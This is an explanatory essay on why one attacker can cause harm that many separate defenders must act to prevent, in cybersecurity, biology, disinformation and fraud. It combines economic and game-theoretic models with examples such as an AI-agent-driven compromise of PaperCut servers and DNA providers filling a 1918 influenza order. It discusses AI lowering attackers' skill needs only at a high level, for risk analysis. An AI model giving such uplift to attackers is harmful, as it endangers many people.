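# Why harm can take one actor while defense takes many, in four areas of AI risk

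## What the asymmetry is, and what it is often confused with

In computer security, public health, public information and finance, one person or a small group can sometimes do harm that only many separate parties, each acting in time, could have prevented. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) care about this imbalance because AI may let fewer and less skilled people carry out such attacks. It may also let defenders work faster. The size and source of the imbalance differ by area.

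### One case from each area

In September 2026 security reporters described an attack on PaperCut, a program that offices and schools use to manage printing. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, reported that 440 servers in 48 countries were compromised, and some of the break-ins took less than 30 seconds. Nearly half of the servers had ties to educational organizations, according to Ticong (2026), in *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) attributes the campaign to a suspected Russian-speaking "actor", a word that in security reporting can cover a group as well as a person. A patch, a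 change to software that removes a flaw, protects only the systems where it is installed, so keeping this attacker out by patching would have required each of the 395 breached organizations to act.

There is no recorded case in biology as clear. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, names Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither used an agent that spreads from person to person. Amodei worries about a contagious pathogen, which would spread on its own after a single release, while doctors, laboratories, health agencies, vaccine makers and the public would all have to work quickly to organize detection, vaccination and treatment across a whole population.

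In disinformation, one person could make a fake video of a politician with a free tool and post it on six platforms. Each platform would then have to find and label its own copies, and newsrooms would have to check the story before repeating it. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, use such deepfakes as their example of an attack that takes less coordination than a comprehensive defense. They argue this from general considerations and do not measure it.

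Fraud is a little different. Suppose a criminal clones a company director's voice, rings the accounts department and asks for an urgent transfer. Any one of three parties could stop the payment. The clerk could refuse it, the company's bank could hold it, or the receiving bank could freeze it. But the criminal can ring another company tomorrow, with another clerk and perhaps another bank. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that the use of AI in scams and fraud is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

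### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that "the attacker has the advantage" may mean that one defender has many openings to guard, that many separate defenders must each act, or that the attacker moves faster or more cheaply. Any of these claims can be true where the others are false. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defensive one, and versions of all three claims appear there, on both sides.

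When a system has many openings, an attacker may need only one. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses and a weak offensive AI that finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand lies outside the million, the attacker has a way in. If the defender has closed 999 of every 1,000 holes that anybody could find, an attacker who finds 1,000 holes at random still has about a 63 percent chance that at least one is open. This assumes that the two sides search independently. If the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one finds, the attacker has no way in. Many intrusions also require getting past a firewall, then an antivirus program, then software that watches for odd behavior. A slip at any stage can give the intruder away, so layered defenses reverse the usual slogan that the attacker has to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every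 time.

The number of defenders is a separate matter, and Lohn, perhaps surprisingly, counts it among the advantages of defense. Almost everybody has systems to protect, and few people attack them. When one defender spots a new technique, the others can have a signature for it soon afterward, often automatically. The large number of defenders also supports a large market in security products. This is a good argument about how defenders learn of an attack, but it is weaker when each of them must then act. If 400 organizations each have a 99 percent chance of acting in time, independently of one another, the chance that all 400 succeed is under 2 percent, and on average four will fail. An attacker who wants one particular organization has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it unprotected, but one who will accept any of the 400 will almost always find a target.

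Attackers can move faster than defenders, but attacks take time too. The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive worms, quickly used a leaked attack method. Defenders have to test a fix before installing it, because an update that crashes a hospital's computers also does harm, and they often need approval. But an intruder may have to study the target, get in, gain further privileges and move from machine to machine, and Lohn points out that one slow stage makes the whole campaign slow. It is also hard to establish that attacks are cheap in general, because the cost estimates for offensive operations that Lohn cites differ by six orders of magnitude.

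From here on, "the asymmetry" means that many separate defenders must act against one attacker. The other two claims are relevant because the number of openings affects how likely each defender is to fall, and the attacker's speed determines how long the defenders have to act. Without a deadline, even 395 organizations would all act eventually.

### The basic terms

The *offense-defense balance* is the ratio of what an attacker must spend to succeed at a given kind of attack to what a defender must spend to prevent it. Suppose a $100 lock keeps a bicycle safe from any thief who has not bought a $300 grinder. The ratio is 3 to 1, which favors the owner. But the same grinder opens every lock of that kind on the street. If fifty owners each buy a lock, they spend $5,000 in total while the thief still spends $300, and the ratio is about 1 to 17. Much of the asymmetry arises because the attacker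 can reuse a single purchase, while each defender has to pay separately.

The offense-defense balance depends on the attacker, the victim and the attacker's aim. In a hypothetical war described on the blog The Course Correct, seizing half of a mountainous country costs three times as much as defending it, while seizing the whole country costs the same as defending it, because a small population must then spread out over all the territory. Lohn doubts that a single definition of the balance is feasible or even desirable, since people also use the phrase to mean the extent of damage, the power to coerce, or inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Defining the balance by cost is most useful here because people then have to say whose costs they are counting.

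An *aggregation rule* describes how separate defenders' efforts combine into the protection they all get. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates three such rules with city walls. Here, x₁ and x₂ are the efforts of two defenders.

- *Total effort*, x₁ + x₂: the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. People bailing out a boat are in the same position.
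- *Weakest link*, min(x₁, x₂): the wall varies in height, and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point.
- *Best shot*, max(x₁, x₂): the city has several walls and only the highest matters. In a house with three smoke alarms, the most sensitive one decides when the family wakes.

The standard example of the weakest link comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, ringed by dikes. Each inhabitant builds the stretch along his own shore, and when the sea tops the lowest stretch, it floods everybody. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, found a flaw in this example. An owner can build a dike around all of his own land, including the inland border. On a square island split equally between two owners, that dike would be three times the length of one side of the island, while a dike along the owner's shore alone would be twice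 that length. The longer dike costs more, but it keeps him dry whatever his neighbor does.

This objection matters beyond islands. A school that has patched its print server is safe from the PaperCut flaws even if the school next door never patches, like an islander who has ringed his own land. Each victim of such an attack adds its own losses to the total, and one careless school does not endanger the rest. That no longer holds when intruders can reach one organization through another, for instance through a supplier whose software many customers run. Contagious disease is closer to the original island, since an outbreak that one country misses can spread to others, although a well-vaccinated country is partly protected. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, find such intermediate cases common across borders. Economists call a good "weaker-link" when the smallest effort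 counts most but the others still count for something, and "better-shot" when the same is true of the largest.

A *central defense* is a measure that one party can take on behalf of everyone. A waterworks that chlorinates the supply protects every household in town, including those that take no precautions of their own. An automatic software update can similarly protect all of a vendor's customers, but a mistake in the update also reaches all of them. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers in many industries and grounded flights.

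A *chokepoint* is a step that most attacks of a kind must pass through and that few parties control, like the only bridge out of a town after a robbery. Ordering DNA from the companies that make it is a candidate in biology, because those companies could screen orders. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. This is a weakest-link problem again, since an attacker needs only one provider that fills the order, so a chokepoint helps to the extent that all the parties controlling it do their job.

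The *exposure window* is the time between when an attack becomes possible and when a given defender is protected. Each defender has a separate window, so an average can mislead. A fix that reaches most machines within a week may leave the last tenth vulnerable for a year. *Biosurveillance*, the continuous search for signs of an outbreak in patients, travelers, wastewater and other samples, aims to shorten the early part of the window, before anyone knows there is a threat.

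### What AI may change

AI could reduce both the number of people an attack needs and the skill they must have. Amodei argues that people able to make a plague seldom want to, because they tend to have long training, a career and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill at random mostly lack the discipline and knowledge. An AI that walks an ordinary person through the work step by step would break this negative correlation between ability and motive. He considers the best objection to be that many violent people may not choose such a project, which takes months of patience and could infect them. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since one person with the motive is enough.

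In software, the change is more one of scale. One operator with hundreds of agents can work on many targets at once, which used to take either a team or a crude automatic worm. That may change who is worth attacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reports Cormac Herley's 2012 conclusion that attackers pick targets where a break-in is likely to be profitable. Many badly defended organizations may be safe because they aren't worth the trouble, and they lose that protection if AI lowers the cost of each attempt.

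Speed could favor either side. Lohn suggests that defenders may have more to gain, because attackers are already fast while defenders often install fixes much more slowly than they could. Small organizations that cannot afford a security team might gain the most from a capable AI defender, and could become harder targets than large companies because they have fewer systems to protect. But where fixes must wait for approval, for example from a committee that meets monthly, faster tools on both sides help the attacker more, because they don't shorten the wait.

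### Where the idea comes from

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. George Quester wrote a book on it in 1977, and Robert Jervis, whom Lohn credits with starting the theory, published an influential article in 1978. The theory was that states are more likely to attack when technology makes attacking easier than defending. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann gave the balance an early formal definition, as a ratio of costs. On land the defender usually had the advantage, and a rule of thumb held that an invader needs three soldiers for every defender. Many writers on cyber conflict believe the attacker has the advantage in their field, though there is no consensus. This research mostly considers conflicts between one state and another, so the question of how many defenders must act rarely comes up.

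That question came from economics. In 1983 Hirshleifer published a paper on public goods, which everybody enjoys once somebody provides them, and asked what happens when the amount available is the smallest or the largest contribution instead of the sum. Varian later applied all three rules (sum, smallest and largest) to computer systems whose reliability depends on teams of programmers and administrators, and worked out how much effort each would choose to make.

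The idea of the lone attacker came into the discussion from philosophy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. His hypothesis is that technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out illegal acts, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

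Bostrom specifies the number of attackers more carefully than the usual retellings of his examples do. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, the danger to civilization would be that hundreds of people would each destroy a city; no single person could devastate it. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to make, most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions from one release, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization. So whether one attacker is enough depends on how far the harm from a single act spreads, as well as on how easy the act is.

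Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage, whether by guns, germs, computer hacking or other usual means. His request for such data is fair, and thought experiments cannot provide it.

Bostrom also describes a vulnerability as "opening" when a dangerous capability arrives and "closing" when affordable protection does, and he would like protective technologies to come first. *Defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, is the strategy of developing and spreading protective technology faster than harmful technology. The Course Correct treats the agenda of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as the standard version of this strategy for AI.

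### What the evidence has to settle

One attacker may not be enough. Aum Shinrikyo was an organization. Conti, a gang that extorted money by locking up victims' files, advertised jobs that required significant knowledge and training, which suggests that one person could not manage alone. The PaperCut campaign is evidence that one attacker can be enough, if a single person was behind it.

Defense can also take just one actor. Hundreds of organizations had to patch their own print servers, but a vendor can sometimes update everyone's machines overnight, and a bank can stop a payment that a deceived clerk has already approved.

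## Models of how many defenders must act

The aggregation rules (total effort, weakest link and best shot) describe how separate efforts combine, but not how much effort each defender will make. To work that out, Varian supposes that defender i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, the smallest or the largest of the efforts. The defender's expected payoff is then

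vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ

More effort always raises P, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. A defender whose effort counts therefore keeps going until a little more effort is worth exactly what it costs, which happens where vᵢP′(F) = cᵢ. (P′ is the rate at which P rises with effort.)

### Three offices and one system

Suppose x units of effort give a system a reliability of P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so that one unit gives 63 percent and two give 86 percent. Three offices depend on the system, and each values it at 10. A unit of effort costs the first two offices 1 each, and costs the third 5 because it has old equipment and no technician. Since P′(x) = e^(−x), an office acting alone would add effort until its marginal benefit, 10e^(−x), fell to its cost per unit. Either of the first two offices would stop at ln 10, about 2.3 units, which gives 90 percent reliability. The third would stop at ln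 2, about 0.7 units, which gives 50 percent.

Under total effort, the two cheap offices together supply 2.3 units, in any split. The costly office supplies nothing, because this is more than it would have supplied alone. The defender with the highest ratio of benefit to cost therefore determines reliability, which is 0.90. A working system is worth 30 to the three offices together, so the best reliability for the group is 0.97, where 30e^(−x) = 1. The offices fall short of this because each ignores the 20 that the system is worth to the other two. Best shot gives the same two reliabilities, but one cheap office supplies all the effort.

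Under weakest link, no office gains by doing more than the least active one. The two low-cost offices therefore match the high-cost one at 0.7 units, and reliability is 0.50. Raising the group's protection by one unit takes one unit from every office, at a total cost of 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, so the best level for the group is where 30e^(−x) = 7, which gives a reliability of 0.77. Even a perfectly organized group ends up with less protection than under total effort, because all three offices have to supply each unit.

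Now suppose that a donor can halve the cost of effort for one office.

| Reliability | Total effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Offices left to themselves | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Best for the group | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Donor helps one cheap office | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Donor helps the costly office | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Under the weakest-link rule, where protection depends on the office that does the least, only help for the high-cost office raises protection. With help, the low-cost office would be willing to do 3 units, but it still stops at 0.7 because the high-cost office does. Under the total-effort rule, where protection depends on the sum of all the offices' efforts, only help for the low-cost office raises protection. A donor who doesn't know which rule applies could easily spend the whole budget on the wrong office.

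The cheap offices could also fund the improvement themselves by paying the costly office. Moving from 0.50 to 0.77 leaves the costly office about 1.1 worse off and each cheap office about 1.9 better off, so if each cheap office paid 0.6, all three would be better off.

Having many defenders does no harm in this model if they are all identical. If the third office's cost had also been 1, the offices would have reached 0.90 under weakest link, which would also have been the best level for the group. Varian proves that identical defenders reach the group's best level under weakest link, however many there are. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, found that the shortfall tends to be smaller under weakest link than under total effort, and larger under best shot. Under weakest link nobody can free ride, since anyone who does less lowers their own protection too. Hirshleifer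 thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

The trouble comes from differences among defenders, and a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs. If one organization in ten resembles the third office, a group of three has a 27 percent chance of including at least one, and a group of twenty has an 88 percent chance. Varian therefore concludes that as the number of defenders grows, systems become less reliable under weakest link and more reliable under total effort.

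This result may be too optimistic about large groups, for two reasons. First, 0.50 is only the best of many possible outcomes. If every office expects the others to make an effort of 0.2, none gains by doing more, and the same is true of zero. Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing alone. Varian treats the highest-effort equilibrium as the likely one because everybody prefers it, and shows that it is the only one left if the defenders move in turn and can see what the others did. Whether real people reach it is a question for experiments. Second, effort in this model always produces the intended protection, whereas in a large group somebody will usually fail by bad luck, even if the members are all alike.

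### Making the careless pay

Strict liability can correct the shortfall under total effort, but not under weakest link. Under this rule, a defender pays for the losses of others whenever the system fails, no matter how careful he was. Take two defenders under total effort, and make the one with the lower cost liable to the other. He now maximizes v₁P − v₂(1 − P) − c₁x₁, so he stops where (v₁ + v₂)P′ = c₁, which is the group's optimum. The other defender gets v₂ if the system works and v₂ in compensation if it fails, so he makes no effort. This is fine under total effort, since the defender with the lower cost should do all the work. Under weakest link, however, protection equals the smaller of the two efforts, so full compensation reduces it to zero.

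Varian therefore turns to negligence. A court sets a standard of due care at the group's optimum, x*. A defender who meets the standard owes nothing, and one who falls short pays the others' losses if the system fails. Suppose the second defender meets the standard. The first would never exceed it, because the extra effort would be wasted. Below it, a little more effort is worth

(v₁ + v₂)P′(x) − c₁ > (v₁ + v₂)P′(x*) − c₁ = c₂ > 0

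to him, so he keeps going until he reaches x*. Nobody then receives compensation, and so nobody can afford to be lazy.

For the three offices, x* is about 1.46 units. If the costly office stopped at its preferred 0.7, the system would fail half the time and the office would owe 20 each time, so its expected payoff would be about −8.5. Meeting the standard gives it 0.4, less than the 1.5 it had before liability but much more than −8.5.

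The court needs to know the right level of care and to establish afterward how much care each party took. Establishing this may be feasible for a patch, since installing one leaves a dated record, but harder for vigilance. Varian also sees the standard as a way to choose among the many equilibria, since everyone then knows what level of care to expect from others. The same choice of rule arises when a bank and its customer could each have stopped a fraudulent payment.

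### When a neighbor's neglect makes care less worthwhile

Varian's defenders share one system, but Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, considered defenders with separate property who can pass harm to one another. Their main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 came from Malta in a bag that nobody inspected when it was transferred at Frankfurt and London.

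Suppose a bomb would cost either of two airlines 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that does not screen has a 20 percent chance of suffering an explosion from its own bags and a 10 percent chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. (These probabilities are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.) If the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of 200. If the other airline doesn't, an airline that screens pays 185 and still faces an expected loss of 100 from transferred bags, for a total of 285, while not screening has an expected cost of 280. It is therefore an equilibrium for both airlines to screen, at a cost of 185 each, and also for neither to screen, at an expected cost of 280 each.

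Screening is worth 20 less to an airline when its neighbor doesn't screen, because sometimes the airline stops one bomb but another, transferred from the neighbor, destroys the plane anyway, and the money spent on screening is wasted. This assumes that a second disaster adds nothing to the first, which is reasonable for an aircraft but less so for a company that thieves can rob twice. If losses added up, screening would be worth 200 whether or not the neighbor screened.

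Computer networks are worse than airlines in this respect because a bomb explodes only once, while an infected machine can infect all the others. With the same figures, a computer's owner would pay up to 200 for protection if all the other machines were safe. That limit falls to 180 with one unprotected neighbor, about 77 with nine, and about 1 with forty-nine. Vaccination works the opposite way, since a person has more reason to get the vaccine when surrounded by unvaccinated people.

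Because the bad equilibrium rests on expectations, a small intervention may end it. In the example, a fine of slightly more than 5 would persuade one airline to screen even if the other did not, and the other would then want to screen without any fine. An airline association could instead refuse bags from airlines that don't screen. Kunreuther and Heal find that liability for damage to others would also work in theory. In practice, someone has to prove whose bag exploded, which took months of forensic work after Lockerbie.

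However, assuring defenders that others will act does not always help. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contains a theorem about financial firms that can spread losses to one another. Each firm guards against the losses that would come back to it through the network and ignores those it would pass on, so the best-connected firms underinvest most. A firm's best choice in this model does not depend on what the others do, so a promise that they will all take precautions would not change it. To get the firm to do more, a regulator would have to pay it or charge it for the harm it can spread.

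### Adding an attacker

In the models so far, the system fails by chance. When there is an attacker, the defenders' effort also affects how hard he tries. Varian briefly considers one attacker against one defender, where the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If protection costs the defender little relative to what he stands to lose, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If attacking costs less relative to the gain, the defender has to try as hard as he can and the attacker keeps attacking.

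Chowdhury and Topolyan's *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* models a contest between a group of attackers and a group of defenders. The attackers' strength is the greatest effort any one of them makes, X₁, and the defenders' strength is the smallest, X₂. The defenders win with probability X₂/(X₁ + X₂). In every equilibrium, exactly one attacker is active, while all the defenders are active and make the same effort. A second attacker who made less effort than the first would add nothing to the group's strength, so he makes none. But a defender who made less effort than the others would lower the whole group's strength to his own level.

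If each attacker values winning at v₁ and each defender at v₂, the best equilibrium for the defenders has

X₁ = v₁²v₂/(v₁ + v₂)² and X₂ = v₁v₂²/(v₁ + v₂)²

If every player values winning at 100, each active player spends 25. Ten defenders then spend 250 in total against the attacker's 25, and they still win only half the time. A hundred defenders would spend 2,500 against the same 25 and would also win half the time.

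If the ten defenders' efforts added up instead, they would spend 25 between them and also win half the time. In this example, the weakest-link rule multiplies the defenders' total spending by ten without changing their chances. Under that rule, their chances fall if one of them values protection less. If nine defenders value protection at 100 and the tenth at 25, every defender spends 4, the attacker spends 16, and the defenders win 20 percent of the time. Ten defenders who all value it at 100 can end up with the same spending and the same chances if each expects the others to spend only 4.

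In this theorem, only one attacker acts because the attackers share a prize. That assumption fits members of a movement who would all celebrate the same success, but not extortionists who each want a separate ransom.

A related game has one defender with many targets, so it models the number of openings but not the problem of getting separate parties to act. Clark and Konrad devised it in 2007, and Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta showed in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (2018) that its equilibrium is unique. The defender must hold all n targets, while the attacker needs only one. Each side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the money spent there. If success is worth D to the defender and A to the attacker, and D is at least (n − 1)A, then on each target the defender spends AD^(n+1)/(A + D)^(n+1) and the attacker spends A²D^n/(A + D)^(n+1).

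With four targets, D = 200 and A = 40, the defender spends 16.1 on each target and the attacker spends 3.2, for totals of about 64 and 13. The defender outspends the attacker five to one, so it holds any given target five times in six. Its chance of holding all four is (5/6)⁴, or 48 percent. With seven targets, the condition on D fails and the defender leaves every target undefended one time in six.

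The attacker in this game attacks every target, even though winning one is enough, because the first money spent on a target raises his chance of success more than the last. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) removes luck, so whoever sends more force to a target wins it. The attacker then strikes at most one target, chosen at random, with a random amount of force. (In the laboratory, people often attack only one target even under the lottery rules.) The defender doesn't know which target will be attacked and has to cover all of them. With the same four targets and valuations, the attacker doesn't attack 20 percent of the time. The defender spends an average of 80 to the attacker's 16 and keeps all four targets 60 percent of the time.

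In both games, the players decide how much to spend. When budgets are fixed, a defender of n targets does as well as if there were one target and the attacker's budget were n times as large. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, Paarporn and Marden (2026) give the probability that the defender holds every target as X/(2nY) if X is less than nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise, where X is the defender's budget and Y is the attacker's. With ten targets and equal budgets, that probability is 5 percent. The defender needs ten times the attacker's budget for an even chance of holding all ten, and fifty times for a 90 percent chance.

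All this assumes that money spent on one target does nothing for the next. A central defense avoids the problem because it covers every target at once. Being able to reallocate resources also helps a little. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) models a defender whose resources may work against several kinds of attack. Suppose an attacker has one unit of effort for phishing and one for malware, and the defender has 1.8 units of protection against phishing and 0.2 against malware. By the paper's formula, the defender succeeds 9 percent of the time if each resource works against only one kind of attack, and 25 percent if all of it can be used against either.

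### How many people might attack

Extortionists and killers with separate grievances do not stand aside because somebody else is already attacking. If N people each attack with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a thousand people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent, the same as for the attacker who found a thousand holes. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, extended this calculation over time to ask how long a civilization lasts when many of its members could end it. If each of N capable people has a chance p of attacking per year, the median wait for the first attack is about 0.7/(Np) years, so doubling N halves the wait.

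To estimate N, Sotos searched a database of medical papers and counted about 180,000 people who had written at least five publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a median wait of 3.8 years for that group if p is one in a million a year. It gives 251 years for 2,755 capable parties, but 4.2 years if one of them has a 15 percent chance of acting each year. One such person adds as much risk as about 160,000 people at one in a million, so counting people able to attack can be very misleading if nobody knows what they want.

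These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million probability. Making and releasing a plague that ends civilization takes far more than the ability to publish five papers on genetics, and Sotos also assumes the weapon will work. If his count and that probability had both been right, civilization would have had only about a 20 percent chance of surviving the nine years since 2017. The attackers may not be independent either, because a well-publicized attack can inspire imitators and an arrest can deter them.

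The same formula applies to people who mean no harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, and with five it is 58 percent. In effect, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and Thomas Austin, who thought that a few "could do little harm," did so on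 his own.

Unlike an attack, this *unilateralist's curse* results from honest error, so it has different remedies. People could share their information, or hold a vote and respect it. Each could also correct for their own optimism, without talking to anyone, by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. If most proposals are about neutral, each of four people in this position should act only if they estimate the value to be above 1. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped a line of genetic research until they could agree on safety rules. These remedies would not restrain someone who wants to do damage.

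The curse works in reverse for joint defenses. When a measure needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic party decides, so the defense can fail at its weakest link even if every party is conscientious. If the measure has a true value of +1 and five well-meaning parties judge it with the same errors as before, at least one will block it 58 percent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favor their advice to conform, since dissidents and mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. They suggest that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that some excess of boldness did them good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on the concession. Neither side disputes the arithmetic, but how far it should restrain anyone depends on how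 strongly other pressures already discourage acting alone, which varies from field to field.

### When the attacker has to succeed everywhere

In all these games, one success is enough for the attacker. Inside a single well-defended organization it may not be, because an intruder has to get past every layer of defense. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, writes the chance of at least one breach as

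1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

where n is the number of layers, p is the chance that a layer fails and N is the number of attempts. Take layers so poor that each fails half the time, and let the attacker try 100 times. With five layers, the chance of a breach is 96 percent. With ten, it is 9 percent. Each new layer halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the attacker has to double the number of attempts to keep up.

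Extra layers can make up for a large number of defenders. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts on each of 400 organizations, or 40,000 in all. With ten layers at each organization, at least one breach is practically certain. With nineteen, the chance of any breach is about 7 percent. Nine more layers are enough to offset a 400-fold increase in targets, but every organization has to add all nine.

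The weak point of this argument is its assumption that layers and attempts are independent. If one attempt in fifty gets around all ten layers at once, for example with an administrator's stolen password, the chance of a breach in 100 attempts rises from 9 percent to 88 percent. A hundred copies of the same attack are not independent either, but this helps the defender, because defenses that stop one copy will usually stop the rest. Lohn notes that worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) repeat the same attack in this way today, but that AI could make each attempt different.

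An attacker is even more dangerous if he learns, so that each layer stays broken once he has beaten it. Ten layers that each fail half the time then delay him for about ten attempts, instead of about a thousand, and the defender depends on detecting him. Lohn gives an example with 100,000 attackers and 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break. If the defender has a 5 percent chance of detecting each attempt and repairs every layer after each detection, the chance that any attacker gets through is below 5 percent. Lohn assumes that the attackers do not share what they learn.

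Backups also reverse the rule. Kovenock and Roberson include best-shot networks, which survive if any one of their targets survives, as a company's records do if a single copy is left. An attacker has to win every target to destroy such a network.

Attackers can be a weakest link themselves when they have to stay hidden. Chowdhury and Topolyan built their model with this case in mind, and their leading example is a price-fixing cartel, in which the "defenders" are companies concealing a crime and the "attackers" are competition authorities. If one company gives itself away, all of them are caught, and only one authority has to find the evidence. The same holds for a terrorist group while it is planning, because it is enough for either the CIA or the FBI to uncover the plot. Once the group is ready to strike, the roles change, and the agencies have to stop every attack.

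An attack that needs more people is more likely to be discovered. If each member of a plot has a 5 percent chance of giving it away, a plot of ten people has about a 40 percent chance of being exposed, compared with about 10 percent for a plot of two. If AI allowed two people to do the work of ten, investigators would lose most of their chances to find out in advance.

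## Models of speed and scale

Suppose an attacker and a defender are both searching a program for the same flaw. If the attacker finds such flaws at an average rate of a per month and the defender at a rate of m, and luck alone decides when each search succeeds, the attacker gets there first with probability

a/(a + m)

With a = 1 and m = 3, the attacker's chance of winning the race is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. If a new tool doubles both rates, the chance is 2/(2 + 6), still 25 percent, but the race ends sooner. To cut the attacker's chance to 10 percent, the defender would have to triple its rate while the attacker's rate stayed the same.

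In the formula, the race ends when one side finds the flaw. That is roughly right for an attacker who can quickly use the flaw to break in, but a defender still has to write a patch, and then everyone who runs the program has to install it.

### Waiting for everyone to install

Suppose that half of all organizations have installed a patch 43 days after its release. Assume, for illustration, that installation follows an exponential curve, so that every further 43 days halves the number still exposed. The share exposed after t days is then 2^(−t/43), and 94 percent of organizations are still exposed to an attack on day 4. If half installed the patch within one day instead of 43, only 6 percent would still be exposed on day 4. Among 400 organizations, the attack could reach 375 in the first case and 25 in the second.

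| Median time to install | Share exposed on day 4 |
|---|---|
| 43 days | 94% |
| 16 days | 84% |
| 8 days | 71% |
| 4 days | 50% |
| 2 days | 25% |
| 1 day | 6% |

Cutting the median from 43 days to 16 would do little against this attack, though it would be a big achievement for most security teams. The share exposed depends on the ratio of the attacker's time to the defenders' median, and halving the median helps most when the two are already about equal. If attackers strike on day 4 instead of day 40, the share exposed rises from 52 percent to 94 percent, and defenders have to install ten times faster to bring it back to 52.

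A single median also hides differences among defenders. Suppose 90 percent of organizations have a median of one day and the other 10 percent have a median of 43 days. After a month, about 6 percent of all organizations are still exposed, nearly all of them in the slower group. Speeding up the faster group would not protect any more organizations by then.

The exponential curve probably understates how long the slowest organizations stay exposed. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 flaws in open-source projects and found that the time projects took to write a fix after a report was heavy-tailed, meaning that very long delays are not rare. It did not measure how long users took to install the fix. On an exponential curve with a median of 43 days, about 0.3 percent of organizations are still exposed after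 a year. On a heavy-tailed curve with the same median, such as (1 + t/73)^(−1.5), about 7 percent are.

### The defender's longer route

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the whole race between attacker and defender in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, a working method of using it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which installation takes another nine weeks. The probability of completing each step in a given week depends on the AI model in use.

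When both sides use the same AI, moving from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raises attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's losses fall only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on unpatched systems. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's longer route.

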